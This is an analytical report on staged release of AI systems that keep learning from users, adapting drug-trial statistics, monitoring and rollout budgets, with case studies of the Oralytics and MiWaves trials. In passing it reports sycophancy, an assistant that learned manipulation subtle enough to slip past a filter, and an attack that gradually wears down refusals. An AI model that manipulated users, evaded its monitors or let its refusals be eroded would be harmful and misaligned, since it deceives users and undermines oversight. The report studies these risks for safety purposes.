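Developers can withdraw software faster than doctors can undo a treatment. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas a drug may have damaged a patient's liver permanently by the time anyone notices. Developers may also be able to train a fault out of a system, which is impossible with a molecule. These are reasons to release a learning system on less evidence than a drug would need. But restoring an old version helps only with harms that end when the software changes. By then, someone may have ended a relationship on a chatbot's advice, and insecure code written by an AI may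 be running in hundreds of other programs.

When all users share one version, they are all exposed to its faults. In the melanoma trial, doctors could learn from one patient's reaction before treating many more. At Cursor Tab's 400 million requests a day, a fault that affected 0.01% of them would cause 40,000 failures in the first day, which is a strong reason to limit how many people receive a new version. Separate weights for each user would contain the damage, but there could be too many versions to test individually. Chan imagines half the world's adults each having an assistant that learns about their own life, which would mean billions of versions.

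Evidence about software can arrive much sooner than evidence about drugs. Tab's developers collect millions of responses in two hours, while researchers running an adaptive trial may wait weeks for a single patient's result. A stage of release could therefore be much shorter than a trial phase if the harm appears quickly. But if a security flaw takes six months to come to light, adding users won't shorten the wait.

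Unlike patients in a drug trial, users of a learning system can change what the next person receives, and some may deliberately try to make it worse. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an attacker who sends a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions, each of which slightly weakens the system's refusals. Developers would learn little about this risk from a test with cooperative users, so they need some protection against it before opening the system to the public.

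Participants in a drug trial agree to take part after researchers explain the risks, and doctors then follow their health. Chatbot users haven't knowingly accepted the risks, and may not even know that the system is learning. The company may also never find out if a conversation led to harm. Both differences call for more caution.

Users of AI systems also usually have less to gain from taking a risk than patients do. Medicine's boldest exceptions involved people with few alternatives, such as newborns who were likely to die under the old treatment. A programmer whose assistant isn't allowed to learn yet can keep using the frozen version.

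## How much evidence would show that harm is low?

Whichever version a developer tests, the rule for moving to the next stage needs to set a limit on harm, such as harm in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and require enough test cases to show that the system is below it. A developer testing a fairly safe system will often find no harm, and then has to work out how high the true rate could still be.

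### No harm in n cases

Suppose a system does harm in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance of finding no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance equals 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have found at least one harmful case more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Unless n is small, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Drug-safety staff use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in medical journals back to 1975.

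Small studies need the exact formula. If three patients show no toxicity, the 3+3 rule allows a higher dose, but that result rules out only toxicity rates above 63%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a new protective treatment with cisplatin and all keep their hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing damage with the treatment is below 31%. They can't conclude much more, and Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless on so little data.

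AI developers can collect far more cases, but they also expose far more people. The table applies the formula to a chatbot that has ten million conversations a day.

| Cases without harm | 95% upper limit on the harm rate | Harmful conversations a day at that limit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 63% | 6.3 million |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

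The smallest sample that could pass a gate is usually too small in practice. If the true rate of harm is 0.05%, half of what a 0.1% gate allows, the chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 conversations is only 22%, so an acceptable system would usually fail. A developer can avoid this by planning a larger sample and accepting a few harmful conversations. The upper limit on the rate is about 4.7/n with one harmful conversation and 6.3/n with two, so one in 4,700 gives the same upper limit as none in 3,000.

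The limit also applies only to the group as a whole. If 100 of the 3,000 conversations were with teenagers, the upper limit for teenagers is 3%. And 3,000 conversations with the same 50 people provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent ones. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) makes this point about test cases that come from a single user's session.

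### Estimating rare harms from fewer cases

Researchers can sometimes estimate how likely a rare harm is without waiting for it to happen. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small chatbot models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with some randomness, 74% got at least one harmful answer.

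Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is impractical, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of each model by altering its internal activity as it ran. They weighted each harmful answer from the copy by how likely the original was to produce it, compared with the copy. A harmful answer that was 100 times as likely to come from the copy counted as a hundredth of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from sampling the original model directly, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate would take 30,000 harmless answers.

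In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of test requests to a much larger one. They measure how likely each test request is to produce a harmful answer, then use the ten riskiest to predict how likely the worst request in the larger set is to produce one. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

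These methods could make it practical to test more versions of a learning system. But each estimate applies to only one version, and someone has to choose the requests and define the harm. Jones and colleagues also assume that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers, which becomes less likely as a product changes and attracts new users.

### Harms that a monitor misses

So far the calculation assumes that the developer notices every harmful case. If a monitor catches only a share s of them, the chance of detecting harm in any one case is ps, and the upper limit rises to

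3/(ns).

If a monitor catches only half of all harm, it takes twice as many clean cases to show that harm is low as it would with a perfect monitor. Vets use the same arithmetic to show that a country is free of a cattle disease. In *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, the blood test detects 80% of infections, and the aim is to rule out infection in 3.5% of herds or more. The report calculates that vets need negative results from 106 herds. With a perfect test, they would need about 85.

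User complaints would miss most harms if people report chatbot harms as rarely as they report drug reactions. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in which the median rate of under-reporting was 94%. If users reported only 6% of harms, 3,000 conversations without a complaint would put the upper limit on the rate of harmful conversations at 1.7%, instead of the 0.1% it would be if they reported every harm. At ten million conversations a day, up to about 167,000 could be harmful.

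The value of s is uncertain. The cattle test detected 83% of infections under experimental conditions, 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria, and 75 to 80% in later field trials. An AI developer could measure s by mixing known harmful conversations into the data and counting how many the monitor flags, but only for harms the developer already knows how to produce. OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so s for that harm was close to zero, and no number of clean results would have shown that sycophancy was low.

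Learning can also lower s over time. When Williams and colleagues filtered the training data for a simulated booking assistant, it learned a subtler form of manipulation. A developer who uses the same monitor both to filter the training data and to judge the result may be training the system to do harm the monitor misses.

Lonkar simulated a related problem, in which an automatic evaluator overrates bad updates. Each of 3,000 campaigns proposed ten updates, about half of them harmful. The harmful ones lowered performance by 0.10 on the scale used, but the evaluator overrated them by 0.25, so they looked like improvements of 0.15. An approval rule that relied on the evaluator alone let through at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the campaigns. A second rule, which first checked the evaluator against a more reliable procedure on a separate sample, let through no harmful updates. With 5,000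 cases in each sample, the second rule also rejected about a third of the good updates, but with 20,000 it accepted them all. The simulation assumes that a reliable procedure exists, which for something like bad relationship advice might mean paying people to read thousands of conversations.

Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, point out that the basic calculation also assumes every animal is equally likely to be infected and equally likely to be tested. These assumptions are usually false, but vets can use the differences in risk by testing the animals at highest risk. A chatbot developer could similarly check more of the conversations about health or companionship, where harmful answers are more likely or would matter more.

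### Looking at the data more than once

Suppose a chatbot does harm in 0.1% of conversations. A release test that requires 3,000 conversations without harm will wrongly pass it 5% of the time. If the developer responds to each failure by testing another 3,000, the chance of passing within 20 attempts is 64%. The same problem arises when someone keeps adding cases to one sample and stops as soon as the result looks good.

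Software companies already face this problem in canary tests, which compare a new version with the current one on a limited group of users. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) explains that the usual statistical tests limit false alarms only if developers use them once, and why Netflix invested in tests that let developers check results repeatedly. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) argues that, to limit harm to the users in a canary test, developers should detect faults in real time and stop the test at once instead of waiting until the end.

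One solution, common in drug trials, is to plan the looks in advance and divide the permitted error among them. With five looks and a 1% chance of error at each, the total chance of error can't exceed 5%. Showing that the harm rate is below 0.1% would then require about 4,600 conversations without harm instead of 3,000. Trial statisticians often use less demanding formulas, because successive looks share much of their data.

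A developer who wants to check the results at any time can use a confidence sequence. This is a range for the harm rate, recalculated after every case, with a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval provides that assurance only for one sample size chosen beforehand. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction, in which the nth check gets a share of the permitted error proportional to 1/n², so the total stays finite however many checks there are. But after 3,000 cases the range extends 5.8 percentage points either side of the observed rate, which is too wide to be useful for a gate of 0.1%.

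For rare harms, a running score works much better. The developer starts the score at 1, multiplies it by 1.0008 after each harmless conversation and multiplies it by 0.2 after each harmful one. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a harm rate of 0.02% divided by its probability at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the true harm rate is 0.1% or more, the score doesn't rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore check the score after every conversation and pass the system as soon as the score reaches 20. Statisticians call such a score an e-process. The table shows roughly how many conversations it takes to establish a harm rate below 0.1% with this method.

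| Harmful conversations found | One planned look | A look after every conversation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 5,800 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 7,800 |

Checking the results as often as you like requires about a quarter more data here, which is a small increase for a product with millions of users. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to decide when to stop. Testing ends when the whole confidence range is either below or above the permitted rate.

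A monitor that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes monthly monitoring of models that predict loan defaults. At the 5% setting, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months, or 20 checks. A system that is checked at every five-hourly update would reach 20 checks in just over four days. Its developer would need a much stricter setting to avoid frequent needless halts, and would then be slower to notice real harm.

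These counts become harder to interpret when the system changes during the test. If 3,000 harmless conversations are spread evenly over 20 versions, they put an upper bound of 0.1% on the average harm rate. But only 150 of them come from the latest version, so the upper bound on its own rate is 2%, unless the developer has also limited how much it differs from earlier versions. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues, 2021) shows that standard guarantees for machine learning can also fail when a system keeps adapting as it collects the data.

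Lonkar proposes freezing each new version, testing it on fresh cases and dividing one error allowance among all future versions, again in proportion to 1/n². Under the simple test for no harm, showing that the harm rate is below 0.1% would then take about 3,500 harm-free conversations for the first update. The thousandth, after seven months of updates every five hours, would need about 17,300. Cursor Tab receives that many requests in about four seconds, but it would be harder to judge within five hours whether each one did harm.

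### Widening release within a budget

A developer can also cap the total harm during a release and use each stage's results to set the size of the next. Suppose the cap is 100 harmful conversations. After 3,000 harmless ones, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.1%, so the next stage can have 100,000 conversations (100 / 0.001). If none of those is harmful, the upper limit falls to 0.003% and the following stage can have 3.3 million. If 50 are harmful, only 50 more are allowed and the upper limit is about 0.063%, so the following stage can have only about 79,000.

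Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, automate a more careful version of this for software releases. Many companies widen a release on a fixed schedule, as Apple's App Store does over seven days. With Li and colleagues' method, the company instead sets a budget for the total loss and a tolerance, such as a 5% chance of exceeding the budget. The method then works as follows:

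1. Divide the tolerance among the stages. With ten stages, each gets about 0.5%.
2. Release the new version to a small random group, and keep everyone else on the old one.
3. Estimate the new version's effect, the uncertainty in that estimate and how much of the budget remains.
4. Choose the largest next group that keeps the chance of exhausting the budget within that stage's tolerance, up to half of the users.

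If the assumptions hold, the total loss stays within the budget with at least 95% probability. In simulations of ten-stage releases, the method exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time. Li and colleagues also tried it on figures from a six-stage release at LinkedIn. When the algorithm saved part of the budget for later stages, its schedule roughly matched the one LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen.

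The guarantee depends on users not affecting one another's results, and on the new version's effect staying roughly constant or improving. In a simulation where the effect worsened at every stage, the method exceeded the risk tolerance because it based each group's size on earlier, better results. Learning from feedback can break both assumptions, because one user's ratings change what others receive and a flaw in the reward signal can make each version worse than the last.

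The method also measures loss by the new version's overall effect compared with the old one. If that effect were measured as user satisfaction, small gains for thousands of people could cancel out serious harm to a few. A developer would instead need to set the loss budget using a measure of harm alone, without subtracting benefits.

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options and learns which one earns the most reward. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) adds the requirement that the total reward so far must always be at least a set share, say 90%, of what a trusted default would have earned. The other 10% is a budget for losses from trying new options. The algorithm tries a new option only if the total would stay above the floor even on a pessimistic estimate. Otherwise, it uses the default.

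Suppose the default earns 1 point per user and a new option might earn nothing. Each use of the default adds 0.1 points to the budget and each trial of the new option subtracts 0.9, so the algorithm can give the new option to at most one user in ten. Once there is strong evidence that the new option earns at least 0.8, each trial subtracts only 0.1, and the algorithm can use the two options equally often.

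The guarantee holds only with high probability. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that no learning algorithm can promise never to do worse than its baseline, because even a good choice can turn out badly by chance. Wu and colleagues' main method also assumes that each option's average reward stays fixed. For a chatbot, the frozen version could be the default and a learning version the new option, but every update would create another option with no record of its own. The algorithm could also offset a very bad day with gains from an earlier good month. That might be acceptable for a company's revenue, the example Wu and colleagues use, but it is a poor way to protect people.

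### Harms that a count leaves out

A count of harmful cases gives the same weight to a wasted minute and a ruined career. To address this, Chakraborty's 2026 proposal for medical AI that keeps learning tracks whether predicted risks still match what happens to patients, how bad the worst cases are, and how much avoidable loss builds up over time.

Chakraborty measures the worst cases with conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, which here is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Suppose one coding assistant wastes 12 minutes in each of 500 conversations out of 1,000, while another wastes 100 hours in a single one. Both waste 100 hours in total, but the average loss in the worst 50 conversations is 12 minutes for the first assistant and two hours for the second. An assistant that wastes two hours in each of 50 conversations would get the same result as the second. If serious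 harm occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a developer would have to look at a much smaller share than the worst 5%, which would take far more data.

Regret measures avoidable loss as the total difference between the results of the system's choices and those of the best choices in hindsight. Chakraborty gives the example of a program that repeatedly advises doctors to watch a slow-growing cancer instead of treating it. Each recommendation may look reasonable, but for some patients the delays add up. But regret is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient with earlier treatment.

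Chakraborty illustrates the proposal with a simulated system whose ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients stays steady for 12 months. Over that time, the error in its predicted risks rises from 0.02 to 0.12, and its worst-case loss rises from 0.08 to 0.28. Both exceed their safety thresholds by month six. As with the sepsis software, a standard accuracy score didn't reveal the problem. But the example is invented, including the thresholds and the deterioration, so it can't show how early these measures would give warning in a real hospital.

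Any of these measures can miss harms that develop slowly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If dependence on a chatbot takes six months to develop, following a million users for a week provides no direct evidence about it. A developer could watch for an early sign, such as more frequent late-night use, but would first need long-term evidence that the sign predicts the harm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses the use of such substitute measures in systems that make risk decisions. It also points to newer tests that respond only to changes that worsen performance, which helps avoid unnecessary interventions.

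Some harms can spread across society even when no single conversation is harmful. A chatbot that made every user slightly more certain of their political views might damage public debate, including for people who never used it. Comparing users with non-users would then understate the effect. A developer could compare whole towns instead, but there are far fewer towns than users. If none of 20 towns showed a particular harm, the upper limit on the share of towns harmed would still be 14%, at 95% confidence.

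Counting harms is least useful when the harm can't be reversed. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm. A typical algorithm tries every kind of action to see what works, and guarantees that the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. One disaster in a million decisions hardly affects that average. The paper instead multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision to get the chance of avoiding it altogether. If each decision carries a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one in 10,000 decisions is 63%.

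A system that can learn about an action only by trying it must risk disaster to find out whether the action is excellent. If it can ask a mentor, such as a doctor supervising a medical system, it can learn what to do without taking that risk. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even then, they prove that in general an algorithm must either keep asking constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough for standard methods to learn, their algorithm needs help less and less often, and its total extra risk compared with the mentor's shrinks towards zero.

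The system still can't be much safer than its mentor, and it has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. For a coding agent, asking for help might mean getting an engineer's approval before it deletes a database. Limiting the release to a thousand users wouldn't replace that approval, since deleting even one user's database may be a disaster. Learning from feedback could also change how often the agent asks. Composer learned to ask its users too many questions, while Meta's chatbots learned to ask about half as many as before. The developer would therefore need to enforce the approval step outside the network, where updates to the weights can't remove it.

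## Where have learning algorithms already been tested in stages?

Health researchers have tested learning algorithms in stages, first on old data, then in simulations, a small pilot and a registered trial. These algorithms are far simpler than a chatbot, but they do adapt to their users during use. The best-documented one is part of Oralytics, an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth.

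### How Oralytics learns

Each participant in the Oralytics trial received an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing, and an app that could send a prompt twice a day. Too many prompts might annoy people or teach them to ignore the app, so the researchers wanted an algorithm to learn when a prompt was worth sending. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe how it worked:

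1. Every morning, the software collected the facts it needed about each participant: how well they had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had received in that time and whether they had opened the app the day before.
2. A linear model used these facts and the time of day to estimate how much better a prompt would be than no prompt.
3. The software turned the estimate and its uncertainty into a probability of sending a prompt, then made a random draw.
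4. Every Sunday, it re-estimated the model from all the participants' results so far.

Oralytics uses a variant of Thompson sampling, so it is a form of response-adaptive allocation. The algorithm changed the odds of receiving a prompt, not the prompts themselves. All participants shared one model, so one person's brushing affected which prompts other participants received, as in feedback learning.

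The reward was a measure of brushing quality, in seconds, minus a penalty for sending a prompt. The penalty applied to people who had recently received many prompts, and could be larger if they were already brushing well. The researchers therefore built one foreseeable harm, the burden of too many prompts, into the reward.

### From old data to a pilot

*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) reports that the researchers had little data to start from, just brushing records from two earlier studies, one of 32 people and one of 13. They used the larger study to set the model's starting estimates and the smaller one to build simulated participants. Neither study had sent any messages, so the records couldn't show how people would respond to one.

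In *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain how they dealt with this gap. Experts in oral and behavioural health suggested a range of plausible effects, and the team tried candidate algorithms on several simulated populations. The paper recommends looking at the worst-off quarter of users as well as the average, because an algorithm can raise the average while serving some people badly.

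This resembles the sandboxes that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose for AI systems, since it tests a learning procedure before real people use it. It also has the same weakness, because the simulated responses to prompts were informed guesses.

A pilot with ten participants followed in spring 2023, before the team finalised the algorithm. A pilot that small can expose software faults, but it provides little evidence about harm. Even if none of the ten had been harmed, the true rate of harm could still have been as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

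HeartSteps, an earlier project, took the same approach as Oralytics. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes an algorithm that decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity. Its developers used all the data from the app's first version to set the algorithm's starting estimates for the second, and began with a pilot.

### What the algorithm could and could not change

The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. It enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, about five every two weeks. Each took part for 70 days and could receive up to 140 prompts.

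The researchers fixed the update rule before the trial began. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the work, requires researchers to register clinical trials in advance. If the team had kept adjusting the algorithm by hand, other scientists would not have known exactly what the trial had tested. The 2022 guidelines call such design decisions a "one-way door", because researchers can't reverse them during a trial without jeopardising its validity.

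The rule stayed fixed while the model changed every Sunday, which produced roughly 40 versions over the trial. The trial tested the procedure that produced those versions, so its results still apply after the next update.

The learning algorithm could change only the probability of sending a prompt. Participants set the timing when they joined by giving their usual brushing times. Another part of the software chose the message at random from three categories: a chance to win a gift for oneself, a chance to win one for a favourite charity, or a question or feedback about brushing. The researchers also kept the probability of sending a prompt within limits, above 0 and below 1, so that they would have enough data to analyse both sending and not sending one.

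These limits also make the safety problem much easier. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the probability of sending a prompt can't exceed 80%, and that a prompt would do some harm on one in 1,000 of the occasions when the software could send one. Then no version can do harm on more than 0.08% of those occasions (0.8 × 0.1%), even if it learns to send prompts at all the worst moments. A safety test of the prompts would cover every future version, provided the harm doesn't build up from one prompt to the next. Annoyance may well build up, which is a reason to limit the number of prompts per week too.

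### Monitoring and fallbacks

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, say that an algorithm that learns during a clinical trial must safeguard participants and keep the data useful for later research. They sort possible failures into three levels.

| Level | What the failure affects | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
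| Red | Participants' experience, or the scientific value of the data | Far too many or too few prompts | Fix immediately |
| Yellow | The algorithm's ability to learn or choose | Missing data from the toothbrush | Use a fallback, then fix |
| Green | Later analysis | A crash that nobody has documented | Record the details |

Oralytics had three fallbacks, or backup procedures that the team chose in advance. Every morning, the software prepared a schedule of prompts for the days ahead. If the app couldn't get a new schedule, it used the last one it had received. If the software couldn't prepare a schedule, it gave each prompt a 50% chance of being sent. If data were missing or malformed, the software stored what it had but left it out of the weekly update.

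The software emailed the engineers when it detected a fault, and staff checked the number of prompts on a dashboard every day. Because the model was updated weekly, they had several chances to notice a problem before it changed again. Some red failures are still hard to catch in time. If the limit on prompts is weekly, for example, staff may discover a problem only when the week is over.

### What went wrong

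The team needed all three fallbacks. The algorithm's servers went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 participants in November and 24 in January. The stored schedules covered both outages. Other faults affected one to five people.

One of them appeared only as the trial grew. As more participants joined, the software exceeded its per-minute limit on data requests and received empty replies. A ten-person pilot could easily miss a fault like this, which is a practical reason to add participants gradually even after a successful pilot.

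Early in the trial, staff noticed on the dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another part of the system had timed out before receiving its output and had sent some participants blank schedules. Engineers fixed the fault on the next business day. The team classed the fault as green because it lay outside the algorithm, although it affected those participants in the same way as a red failure. A developer who borrowed these categories would do better to rank failures by their effect on users, whichever component caused them.

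In another fault, some participants' phones fell out of sync with the trial's servers, and messages arrived outside the planned 70 days. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) excluded these ten participants, roughly one in eight, from their analysis in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*. A fixed end date is about the simplest limit on exposure, and the trial failed to enforce it for them.

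*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the algorithm itself never sent an unreasonable number of prompts or moved outside its permitted probabilities. This is more reassuring about the software than about what the algorithm might learn. The guidelines count only technical problems, such as malformed data, as failures of learning, and exclude poor starting estimates and changes in the people using the system. An algorithm that learned something harmful from correctly recorded data might therefore go undetected, as long as it sent a normal number of prompts.

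### Did learning help?

The researchers first tested whether what the algorithm appeared to have learned could be due to chance. They picked 16 situations, such as an evening decision about someone who had been brushing poorly. For each one, they simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts made no difference in that situation, then checked whether the algorithm's estimates from the real trial stood out from the simulated ones.

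In some situations, the algorithm had learned whether a prompt helped. It had learned that an evening prompt helped people who brushed for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before, and that a morning prompt was ineffective for people who already brushed for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. In a third situation, the estimates rose over the trial as if the algorithm were learning, but the simulations produced similar patterns by chance, so a developer who looked only at the estimates would have been misled.

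Learning from all participants together also made little difference. In simulations based on the trial's data, the average score was 69.7 seconds with a shared model and 69.4 seconds with a separate model for each participant.

None of this shows that learning improved participants' oral health. Trella and colleagues left the main health analysis to a separate publication. The trial's registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, describes a single group in which a random draw decides whether each prompt is sent. Researchers can therefore compare sending a prompt with not sending one, but they can't directly compare learning with a fixed rule, because no second group used such a rule.

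Restricting what an algorithm can change limits the good it can do as well as the harm. In this trial, the algorithm could not fix the problem of late prompts. Gullapalli and colleagues found that in the 1,808 half-days when a participant both received a prompt and brushed, 47.6% of the prompts arrived after the brushing. People's routines had shifted, or had never matched the times they gave.

In the follow-up trial, the algorithm instead learns to predict when each person will brush and schedules prompts shortly before, while the chance of sending one stays at 50%. (According to the registry summary reproduced in Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, learning also adjusts the frequency and content of prompts, but Gullapalli and colleagues give a more specific account.) Among the first 20 people to finish, 58.8% of the predicted times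 fell within the three hours before brushing, compared with 48.8% of the times participants themselves had given.

According to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, the follow-up trial will enrol 230 people and end in September 2027. A comparison group will use the toothbrush and app but get no personalised coaching. The trial can show whether the coaching works as a whole. The researchers would need a third group that received the same coaching at fixed times to find out how much of any benefit comes from the algorithm's learning.

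### MiWaves

MiWaves, an app to help young adults cut down on cannabis, used a similar algorithm. Its reward signal was less direct, since it was based on how much participants engaged with the app and its messages rather than on how much they cut down. The trial ran from March to May 2024 with 122 people aged 18 to 25 who used cannabis at least three times a week. Each took part for 30 days, and the model changed daily.

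Several things went wrong. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm's records were not corrected, and one person received a decision meant for another. Later, the algorithm crashed when the computer ran out of memory during an update, but it kept using the previous day's rules until the next update succeeded. A chatbot developer could copy this sensible fallback by keeping the last tested version ready.

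Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, recommend that algorithms run without manual changes during a trial. But their own MiWaves team had to change its algorithm after finding that it was getting the time of day wrong. They corrected the code, tested it and released it under a new version number while the study continued. An update rule set in advance must therefore still allow known faults to be corrected, with every exception recorded so that later analysts can tell which decisions came from which code.

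In one HeartSteps study, poor records left researchers unable to reconstruct why the algorithm had made some of its decisions. Step counts sometimes arrived late, and the algorithm used estimates instead. The software kept no copy of the estimates and later overwrote them with the true counts.

### Trial phases for medical AI

Other researchers have adapted the phases of drug testing to medical AI more broadly. Park et al. (2020), in *JAMIA Open*, proposed a series of research phases for AI in healthcare. You et al. (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, proposed four phases: safety, efficacy (how well a tool works in favourable conditions), effectiveness (how well it works in ordinary care) and monitoring. Neither paper reports on a learning system that has gone through the phases. The sequence suits a frozen system best, because further learning would put the safety results out of date.

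Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, set out a more detailed scheme. Their "harness" is a layer of software that controls which medical AI tools may run, for which patients, and when a doctor must approve the result. They propose introducing it in four phases:

1. Test each tool separately, including how it fails.
2. Run the system silently, so that it records what it would have recommended without affecting anyone's care.
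3. Test it in real care, with doctors keeping the final decision.
4. Monitor it afterwards, with triggers set in advance for suspending, retesting or retiring a tool.

Each move to the next phase requires meeting acceptance criteria, with named people responsible and a plan for rollback. Success in the silent phase doesn't by itself justify going live. Xu and colleagues use osteoporosis care as their example, with nine tools ranging from patient education to surgical planning, but they present it as a specification and haven't tried it on patients.

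The harness allows tools to change, but counts any change to a model, prompt or rule as a new version. Before releasing a new version, someone should be able to identify the other tools that depend on it. Identifying these tools and testing every version are practical for developers who retrain a model every few months, but not for those who update it every few hours.

Silent running is also less informative for a system that learns from its users. It can show how often a frozen tool disagrees with doctors. But if Oralytics had run silently, nobody would have received a prompt, so the algorithm would have learned nothing about how people respond to one. The same would be true of a chatbot whose answers nobody saw. A silent phase can test only the starting version, not the versions that feedback will produce.

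### How far do these cases reach?

Oralytics and MiWaves show that researchers can fix a learning procedure in advance, test it in simulation, pilot it and then run it on real people with monitoring and fallbacks. Developers of general-purpose AI could copy most of these steps, but they would find it much harder to reproduce the conditions that made the trials fairly safe.

Oralytics and chatbots differ most in what they can do. Oralytics had two options, to send a prompt or not, and staff could monitor it largely by counting prompts. A chatbot that writes 100 tokens, choosing each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers, and counting its messages would not reveal flattery or insecure code. According to the 2026 monitoring guidelines, large language models bring new problems, partly because their output is unpredictable.

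The stakes were also low, since a bad decision by Oralytics meant an unwanted notification or a missed reminder. Its fallback, sending prompts at random, was about as harmless as its normal behaviour. Participants had consented, the researchers knew who they were, and the trial had an end date. Even so, a trial of 79 people is too small to rule out a harm that affects 3% of users.

The precedent is most useful for products where developers can limit learning to a small decision. Cursor Tab, for instance, learns both what code to suggest and whether to show it. If Cursor froze the part that writes the code and let users' responses change only how often suggestions appear, a test of the frozen part would stay valid after every update. Developers can't separate the two so easily in a chatbot, because it has to answer, and most of the harm it can do comes from what the answer says.

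## What would staged release consist of without formal phases?

Researchers running a drug trial give people a known dose, count harm separately from benefit, compare the participants with other patients, and stop the trial if too many are harmed. A developer releasing a learning system in stages needs a counterpart for each. Dose is the hardest to replace, because a drug's dose is usually a single number, while an AI system has several settings that can make it riskier.

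### What takes the place of dose?

The risk in a release depends on at least five things:

- how many people use the system
- how vulnerable they are
- what the system may do, from answering questions to sending emails or making payments
- how often it updates, and how far each update may change it
- how long it runs between checks.

*Bayesian model averaging for partial ordering continual reassessment methods* explains that researchers can raise the dose of a single drug step by step because they assume that higher doses are more toxic. If one dose does too much harm, they know that lower doses are safer. Combinations of levels on the five scales above have no such order. A chatbot that updates weekly and serves 50 teenagers may be more or less dangerous than one that updates hourly and serves 5,000 adults. Four levels on each scale would give 1,024 combinations, and nobody could rank them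 all in advance.

Cancer researchers face a smaller version of this problem when they test drugs together. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* (Mozgunov, Jaki and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial designed with 20 possible regimens, which combined two doses of the drug niraparib, five doses of an experimental drug called M1774 and two schedules for taking M1774. A higher dose of either drug is more toxic if nothing else changes, but nobody knew whether doubling each dose of M1774 while halving the intensity of the schedule would do more or less harm.

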